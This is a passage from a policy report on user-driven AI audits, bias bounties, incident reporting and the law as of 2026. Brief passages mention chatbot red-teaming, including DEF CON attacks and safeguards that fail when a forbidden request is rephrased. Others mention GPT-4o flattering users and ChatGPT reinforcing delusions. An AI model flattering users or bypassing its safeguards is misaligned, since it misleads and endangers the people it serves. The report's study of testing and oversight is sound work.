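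Both projects asked volunteers to do little more than click a button or share records they already had. This makes it easier to collect a lot of data, but volunteers can't use the tool to investigate a different question. For example, a driver who thinks the app gives the best trips to new drivers would need another tool to check.

### Bias bounties

A bias bounty offers prizes for finding harmful biases, much as software companies pay people who find security flaws. Twitter held one in the summer of 2021 for the image-cropping algorithm it had already studied. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured artificial faces he had altered to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other prizewinners found that it tended to crop out older and disabled people and favoured English text over Arabic.

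Twitter's own study had tested only for race and gender bias. The contest revealed other biases because entrants could choose what to test. According to Lam, Pan and colleagues, successful entrants came from a wide range of backgrounds, and some had no expertise in machine learning. But Twitter had largely stopped cropping photos automatically before the contest began, so the findings were less embarrassing for the company and less useful to its users than they would have been a year earlier.

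In 2022 Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth proposed a bounty in which entrants also repair the model. Each entry has two parts, a rule that identifies a group and a new model for that group. The organiser tests both on data that entrants haven't seen, and accepts the entry if

(group's share of the population) × (old error rate − new error rate) ≥ ε

where the error rates are for the group and ε is the smallest improvement the organiser will accept. The updated system then uses the new model for members of the group and the old one for everyone else.

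For example, suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and an entry cuts the group's error rate from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. If ε is 0.001, the organiser accepts the entry. Every accepted entry lowers the overall error rate by at least 0.001, so the organiser can accept at most 1,000 entries before the error rate reaches zero.

Groups can overlap, so an improvement for women could increase errors for older people, including older women. After each update, the algorithm checks the groups from earlier entries. If one of them now does worse, it returns to an earlier model for that group. This lets an organiser accept entries from many people without one group's gain undoing another's.

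The method is fair to entrants in that nobody has to persuade a judge that their group matters, but it leaves out very small groups. If a group makes up 1 in 2,000 people and the model is wrong about all of them, even a perfect repair lowers the overall error rate by only 0.0005, and the organiser in this example would reject it. A lower threshold would accept the repair, but confirming such small improvements takes much more data.

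This kind of bounty also excludes anyone who can show a problem but can't build a better model. Twitter's contest had lower entry requirements, but it still suited people who could work with the code and had time to compete for an uncertain prize. Both designs give people little opportunity to object to the system's purpose. In the Globus-Harris scheme, an error means a mismatch with the recorded correct answer, so an entrant can't win by showing that the recorded answers are biased.

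### Why companies find user audits difficult

Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had all involved users in testing AI products. Fairness work wasn't an official part of the job for three of them.

Their first difficulty was recruitment. A team working on image search tried to list the relevant groups and found that "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories". Other teams knew whom they needed but couldn't find them. A US company with few Asian employees wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, whose name is disputed. Six of the practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users, so they had trouble reaching communities that their colleagues didn't already know.

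Users sometimes misunderstood the task or left out details the team needed. Their reports were also hard to combine. In ordinary data labelling, a company can discard the answers of someone who constantly disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who noticed the harm. If a sentence insults a group that only one of 40 users belongs to, and the other 39 see nothing wrong with it, a majority vote will hide that user's objection. One objection doesn't prove a general fault, but it is a good reason to ask more people from that group.

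All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to convince managers and colleagues. When one of them could offer only "a complex story", a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". But another practitioner found that users' bad experiences persuaded business owners better than graphs did. A useful report therefore probably needs both a user's account to explain the harm and a follow-up test to estimate how common it is.

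Some companies were also afraid of what users would find. Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity. In one case, users looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. Eight practitioners said that companies give priority to complaints from certain users. One explained that a large group from a major research institute would come before a single user from a community college, even if both raised concerns about the same product.

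Public participation has grown since those interviews. Park and colleagues describe an event at the DEF CON security conference where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies, and later testing programmes run by the US government. Practitioners' needs have also become more specific. The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study wanted to know what the auditors had tested, including the tests that found nothing, and whether the company could replay a successful test after a fix. One said her team would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were, which is a better policy than waiting for enough people to complain. But all four worked in online retail, so they may not be typical.

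There is less sign that recruitment has become easier. The 26 people in the MonitrLLM pilot were students, and the 71 in Park and colleagues' study were all students from one university course. Students are convenient for testing a tool, but much less suitable for finding out how a system treats people who are older, have less education or don't speak English.

### Pay and wellbeing

All 12 practitioners in the interviews paid their user auditors. Payment is simple when each person completes a fixed task, but five practitioners thought it would be difficult when users choose what to investigate. The company would have to decide whether to pay for time, ideas, discussion or results. One team considered paying extra for good feedback but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good".

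Paying people for their time seems best in most cases. If a company pays only for faults, people have a reason to exaggerate and no reason to record tests that found nothing, which the company needs to calculate a failure rate. Bounties have the same problem, and most entrants earn nothing.

Payments to users can be very small. MonitrLLM entered its students in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of $11.54 per student for two weeks, or about $1.46 per report. This may be acceptable for a short pilot where people mainly report on their normal use of ChatGPT. It would work poorly for regular audits, because people who need the money would have little reason to take part.

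Some organisers use social rewards. One company gave users stars for good auditing work, published a leaderboard and let them write recommendation letters for one another. Users enjoyed earning the stars. But a reward that depends on other users' approval could discourage unpopular complaints, and one practitioner worried that user-led audits would further marginalise some groups.

The work can also be distressing. People who use IndieLabel have to read toxic comments, and those who test a chatbot may have to invent harmful situations as well as read the replies. An AI tool can invent some of these situations, but someone still has to judge the output. Members of a targeted group are often best placed to do this, but the material is also most likely to hurt them. Organisers should at least warn participants what to expect and let them skip a topic or stop without losing pay.

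### How much guidance is too much?

Eight of the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' interviews wanted better ways to guide users, such as listing possible harms or suggesting small changes to a search. Six worried that guidance would make users think like the company's own staff. Users who are asked whether an output is biased against women or Asian people may look for those biases and overlook one that only they would have noticed.

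Park and colleagues tested a strong form of guidance. They built a shopping chatbot and asked 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing, to find its faults. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half worked alone first. The AI suggested messages to send, pointed out possible faults in the replies and drafted the report.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
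|---|---|---|
| Messages tested | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that students said had exposed a fault | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average number of testing strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies rated as a high or critical risk | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The AI seems to have helped people who didn't know where to begin. Twenty-four students said its suggestions led them to consider tests they might not have thought of otherwise. But the benefit was uneven, since 35 of the 71 students found no faults under either condition.

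Students may also have reported more faults partly because they became more willing to call something a fault. They decided for themselves whether a test had succeeded, and with AI help they did so after seeing a model's suggestions about what might be wrong. Experts could settle this by judging all the replies without knowing which students had received help.

The students rarely challenged the AI. When it flagged a reply, they chose the same category of fault 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports without changing a word. This agreement is hard to reconcile with the low success rate, because the AI flagged 275 of the 310 replies but students counted only 51 tests as successful. Perhaps many of them left the AI's category in place without much thought. One student said they felt more connected to the reports they wrote alone. A company that receives such reports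 may mistake what is mostly a model's output for users' opinions.

The evidence is less clear on whether the suggestions narrowed what the students looked for. Six students said the suggestions did, and one noticed their own messages starting to resemble the AI's. But the average student tried more strategies with help, and the group covered every strategy on the researchers' list both with and without it.

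The company needs the group as a whole to examine a wide range of subjects. If ten people each examine three subjects that no one else examines, they could cover 30 between them. If an AI persuades all ten to examine the same five, each person examines more subjects but the group covers only five. This didn't happen with the strategies in the study. But the researchers sorted faults into eight categories chosen beforehand, so their results can't show whether students stopped noticing harms outside those categories.

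Teaching people to save the whole conversation, change one thing at a time and repeat a test improves their evidence without telling them which harms to look for. A list of harms or an AI's verdict is more likely to influence what they find. The organiser can reduce this risk by letting people explore and write down their own judgement before showing them the list or verdict, and by keeping both answers. The organiser could also give suggestions to a randomly chosen half of the auditors, to see whether the other half finds things the suggestions leave out.

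## Who should collect user reports, and who must act on them?

The trade-off between access and independence in audits also applies to collecting user reports. Operators can investigate reports best, but they also have the most to lose from them. Outside bodies are more independent but have less access, so most proposals divide the work between the two. Existing law does this only in part, since it requires large AI developers to report a few kinds of severe incident but rarely requires an auditor to examine ordinary users' reports.

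### Operators, customers and outside bodies

The table builds on a comparison by Dai and colleagues of three possible administrators for a reporting scheme.

| | Operator | Organisational customer | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | A hospital, for an AI scribe it has bought | A regulator or non-profit |
| Access | Logs, versions and release dates | Its own staff's use of the product | Mostly what people send in |
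| Independence | Low | Moderate, since it wants a product that works but also chose the product | High, if the operator doesn't fund it |
| Power to fix | Can change or withdraw the system | Can restrict its use or change supplier | Publicity and lawsuits; some regulators can order changes |
| Funding | The company's budget | The customer's budget | Grants, taxes or fees, often insecure |
| Trust | Users may doubt that reporting achieves anything | Staff may worry about their employer's reaction | Depends on its reputation and on confidentiality |

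When people complained about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI knew which version each person had used and could restore the old one. An outside group would have had to guess the version and then persuade OpenAI to act. But an operator can define its reporting scheme too narrowly or ignore the results without telling anyone.

A customer such as a hospital can act before the supplier does. If doctors report that an AI scribe makes mistakes with complicated medication schedules, the hospital can tell staff to write those notes themselves until the supplier fixes the fault. But a hospital sees only its own cases, so a fault that occurs twice in each of 50 hospitals looks minor to each of them, although there are 100 cases in total. Most people who use a chatbot at home have no such organisation to act on their reports.

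Outside bodies differ in whether they can punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It found that regulators usually run the systems meant to hold companies accountable, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run those meant for learning from incidents. One system can rarely do both, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them.

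The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation, but the space agency NASA collects the reports and removes the names. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US railway regulator copied the model, with NASA again collecting reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

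People need a personal reason to report, even when the collector is neutral. Pilots have one because reporting can protect them from having their licence suspended. Chatbot users have no licence to lose, so they need some other reason, such as a reply or a visible fix.

People also tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An outside body that relied on people contacting it directly would miss most complaints about AI. It would do better if operators had to collect reports and send it copies.

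China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. It also requires them to report illegal content, including banned political speech, to the government. Any duty to pass on reports therefore needs limits on what the receiving body can do with them.

### The consumer finance complaint system

AI has no equivalent of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) complaint-forwarding system, described earlier. Under that system, a company has 15 calendar days to answer a complaint, or 60 if it first explains the delay. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 350,000 in 2019. It sent 90% of them to companies, which answered 99.6% on time.

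Companies often answer complaints without providing a remedy. They closed 53% of the complaints with only an explanation, 37% with a non-monetary remedy, such as correcting a credit record, and fewer than 1% with money. The bureau checks whether the answers are complete, accurate and prompt, but these checks don't show whether the same fault keeps occurring. A bank could promptly refund an unlawful fee to all 10,000 people who complained about it and continue to charge everyone else.

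Companies can also influence which complaints become public, because the bureau leaves a complaint out of its public database if the company returns it as suspected fraud. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of them. That agency may have faced unusual abuse, since the bureau says credit repair businesses and others misuse the system. It may also have been quicker than its competitors to call a complaint fraudulent. An independent reviewer could find out by checking a random sample of the returned complaints.

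It is hard to tell how often complaints have led to enforcement. CFPB's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists complaints among the sources that may prompt an investigation. No known enforcement has been based on wider patterns in the database, but an investigator can open a case after reading a few alarming complaints without anyone analysing the rest.

Complaints are now less likely to lead to enforcement. By July 2026, the bureau's current leadership had dismissed or terminated 47 enforcement cases and started one, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026). The group campaigns for stricter financial regulation, but a count of public cases is fairly easy to check.

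The bureau also changed its complaint system in 2026. In February it added three pages of warnings that people must click through before complaining (Bloomberg Government, *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database*). In June it announced a wider overhaul, mainly of credit reporting complaints, to "restore integrity and utility" to the process (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*). On 14 August it stopped publishing people's descriptions of their problems and its charts of the data (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations*).

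Congress had meanwhile cut the bureau's funding nearly in half, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown*. The article cites an analysis that found more than 830,000 unresolved complaints. The bureau's report says only 0.03% of the 2025 complaints, or about 2,000, were still waiting for the bureau in March 2026. The two figures must measure different things.

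The bureau still forwards complaints, and people still get answers. But outsiders no longer regularly get the descriptions in which researchers looked for wider problems.

### Flaw disclosure and adverse event reporting

Two proposals from 2025 would build something similar for AI, each for a different kind of reporter. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and 33 co-authors, is mainly about independent researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems. It addresses a problem that Johnson describes in *Responsible AI Regulation*: these researchers have little legal protection and no shared system for reporting flaws, so many say nothing or tell only one developer, even when a flaw affects several companies' models.

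The proposal has three parts.

1. Researchers use a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing.
2. Developers run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and they promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbour.
3. A central service passes each report to every developer whose system may have the flaw.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and supports the proposal, compares it to the way software companies already accept reports of security flaws. HackerOne would probably gain business from such programmes, but the comparison is reasonable.

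Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, instead propose a government system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm or near misses after release. Developers would have to report certain severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Businesses and users could report other problems voluntarily. The list of events that developers must report would start short so that the agency isn't overwhelmed, and officials would revise it regularly. Existing agencies would handle AI faults in their own fields, so a report about a medical device would go to the FDA.

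The two proposals agree that testing before release isn't enough, that reports should follow a standard format, and that more than one company should learn from each report. Both also include legal protection. Longpre and co-authors want to protect researchers from the companies they test, while Gailmard and colleagues want to protect whoever reports an event, including the developer, from punishment or lawsuits, provided the report is prompt and there was no wilful misconduct.

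They also differ in what triggers a report. A researcher can disclose a flaw before it has affected anyone, whereas an adverse event has already happened or nearly happened. The proposals could work together, but neither is mainly designed to give people answers about their own cases, which is what the CFPB's system does best.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security. But some laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. So a short list of reportable events can work,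 but companies will look for gaps in it.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that starting with rare, severe events could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. Voluntary reports could also go unread. The families who saw ChatGPT reinforce a relative's delusions would probably have been voluntary reporters under this scheme, so its designers would need to specify who must read such reports and by when.

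### What incident databases are for

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review and publish them. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, finds and classifies news reports automatically. Neither can require a company to reply or hand over its records.

Collected user reports help show what kinds of harm occur across the industry. A hospital choosing an AI tool or a researcher planning an audit can search them for problems worth testing.

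Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups, with little involvement from industry or government. Eight of the nine industries they studied had reporting systems besides independent databases.

### The law in December 2026

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't entitle complainants to a decision on their own case. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections apply only to people who learn of a breach through their work, so they cover employees and contractors but not ordinary customers.

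Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, using data from the organisations that use them or from other sources. User reports could be one of those other sources, but the Act doesn't say that providers must collect them. Providers must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

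These duties have little practical effect yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer. Individual users have only the general right to complain under Article 85. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models mentions user feedback and anonymous reporting channels as possible ways to monitor them.

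Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform follows the Act, including its duties to handle users' notices and complaints, and must list any third parties it consulted. The article doesn't require the auditor to ask users what has gone wrong.

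Users can complain to a national regulator under Article 53. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A research team could use Article 40 to test a suspicion like the one about LinkedIn's feed, but the women who raised that suspicion would need researchers to apply for the data.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from both developers and the public. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It is too narrow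 to cover wrong voting deadlines, GPT-4o's flattery or biased photo cropping.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

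Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they have until 31 December to do so, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

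| Law or commitment | Who reports? | Who audits? | Must the auditor consider user reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone may complain; providers must report serious incidents | Mostly the provider itself, with an outside body for some high-risk systems | No explicit duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users may complain to a national regulator | An independent auditor that the platform pays | No, but it must check how the platform handles complaints |
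| California SB 53 | Developers must report critical incidents; the public may | The law requires no independent audit | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers must report critical incidents | The law requires no annual independent audit | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, under rules similar to the other two states' | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Unsettled until the first audits |
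| White House accord | The announced deadlines don't deal with user reports | Outside auditors that the companies hire | Unsettled |

*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended in 2022 that audits consider real-world harm, including through standardised reports from the people affected. Four years later, lawmakers have introduced both audits and complaint channels but have done little to connect them. A simple rule would help by requiring auditors to read a random sample of the past year's user reports, say which ones they tested, and explain why they left out any serious ones.

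### One collector or several?

Several collectors will find more problems than one, because different people see different parts of a system. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft striking wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7%. If an AI system writes a false medical note, the patient, the doctor and the software supplier could each know something different about it.

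The argument for a single collector is that people shouldn't have to work out which office deals with their problem. Scattered reports also hide patterns. In the US, 22 agencies have at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, which partly duplicate one another. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this confusion by taking reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and sending each to the right agency.

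For AI, it would make sense to let people report in several places, but with one form and a shared record. Each conversation or incident would need an identifier. Otherwise, someone who complained to both OpenAI and a regulator would count as two people, and such duplicates could trigger a false statistical alarm.

### Public or confidential reports?

The CFPB gave a serious reason for withdrawing people's descriptions of their problems. It said that the complaints present "only one side of an issue", that it can't practically verify them all, and that publishing them can mislead consumers and unfairly harm companies. Lenders had made the same argument. AFSA's *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), from a trade association for lenders, says that unchecked stories "too often read as verdicts".

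Consumer groups reply that secrecy lets problems grow. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Ruth Susswein of Consumer Action says the public database helped people expose and avoid financial problems. Adam Rust, quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, calls the complaint system an early warning for state attorneys general. State officials can still receive complaints directly from the bureau, so losing public access hurts journalists, researchers and customers more.

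The bureau is right that complaints aren't a representative sample, but this is also true of complaint counts. Removing the descriptions makes the counts harder to interpret, because readers can't tell a trivial grievance from a ruined credit record. Instead of verifying every complaint, the bureau could check 1,000 chosen at random and estimate what share of all complaints are accurate, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

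Confidentiality is easier to justify when the reports themselves are sensitive. Aviation staff report more freely because NASA removes their names. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. But if a report is completely anonymous, an investigator can't ask the reporter for the rest of the conversation.

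Gailmard and colleagues found that all 11 reporting systems they examined release at least some data to the public. An AI reporting system could publish report counts, the number of users and short summaries of confirmed faults, and let approved researchers read the full reports under privacy rules. Long chatbot conversations are too personal to publish by default, even without names.

### Protection for people who test

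Researchers want a safe harbour because without one a company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. They can't demonstrate some faults, such as a safeguard that fails when someone rephrases a forbidden request, without breaking those terms. If researchers stay silent out of fear, attackers can still find a fault that the company doesn't know it needs to fix.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about promising protection to people who test their systems. A researcher and a criminal who ask a chatbot how to build a weapon look the same in the logs. A published method for defeating one model's safeguards may work on other models before anyone can fix them. If the protection is too broad, an attacker can claim to have been testing.

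A conditional safe harbour deals with most of this. Testers would use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they had shown the fault, and give the company a set time to respond before publishing. The waiting period should depend on the fault. Delay makes sense when the fault lets people extract dangerous instructions, but if a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline, publishing immediately protects them.

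Existing protections leave gaps. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and testing for bias may not count as security research. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only certain employees of AI developers. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet the code's conditions.

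Ordinary users could easily fall outside all of these. The women who changed their LinkedIn profiles to male ran a sensible test, but may have broken the site's rules on accurate profiles. A safe harbour for accredited researchers wouldn't have helped them. Protection based on how people behave, not on their qualifications, would suit user-driven audits much better.

### A duty to reply

Written replies would give people a reason to keep reporting and something to dispute or take to a regulator. The CFPB's system shows that companies can answer millions of complaints when they have to.

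However, a duty to answer everyone could take up the time of the people who should be fixing faults. AI companies could also meet it with automatic replies that nobody has thought about. Even the CFPB's deadlines aren't always met. In 2025, 31% of complaints about student loans got no timely response.

The duty could vary with the complaint. Every report would get a receipt and a reference number. A person would read any report of serious harm and give reasons for the company's decision. For common faults, the company would publish one answer saying whether it had confirmed the problem and what it had changed. This rule would have required YouTube to say whether Mozilla's study of regretted videos had influenced its recommendations. YouTube commented publicly on the study but, according to Dai and colleagues, never disclosed this.

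### Who pays?

Outside projects often depend on grants and close when the money runs out. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension that no longer exists. Tax funding is steadier but subject to politics, as the cut to the CFPB's funding shows. Public bodies can also have tiny budgets compared with the companies they oversee. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic.

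The companies have the money, and it is fair to expect them to pay for checking products they profit from. But an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. The DSA limits this conflict, though it still lets the platform pick the auditor. It bans fees that depend on the audit's result and restricts other business between the two before and after the audit.

A levy would make companies pay for audits without letting them choose their auditors. Under the DSA, the Commission already charges the largest platforms an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, to fund its supervision of them. A similar fee on large AI developers could pay for an independent body to collect reports, verify a sample and appoint auditors. That body would still face political pressure, because a government could change the fee or replace the people in charge.

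### Should a clean audit protect a company from later complaints?

Companies would welcome legal protection for passing an audit, and there is a reasonable case for it. Audits are expensive and may uncover something embarrassing, so companies have less reason to let auditors look closely if passing brings no legal benefit. A company that tested carefully and fixed the problems it found also deserves better treatment than one that did nothing.

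A clean audit result applies only to the version, uses and harms that the auditor tested, and even a large test can miss rare faults. The auditor may also have seen only what the company chose to provide. Hacohen warns that an outside audit based on a company's own data can give the company "an illusory seal of regulatory approval". He compares such audits to the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission told companies to obtain in privacy settlements. Those assessments may have reassured the public, but researchers showed that some followed the companies' own agendas.

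Companies can also exaggerate a good result. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes how HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid for an audit of its product. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented the findings, and the company made people accept a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. A rejected candidate would have had trouble finding out whether the audit had covered complaints like theirs.

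The fairest rule would treat an audit as evidence of care but still let complaints proceed. A court or regulator could reduce the penalty if the company had properly tested for the fault and found nothing, but not if the audit never covered it. The company should also lose this protection once users' reports give it good reason to doubt the audit's result, because it can then no longer say it didn't know about the possible fault.
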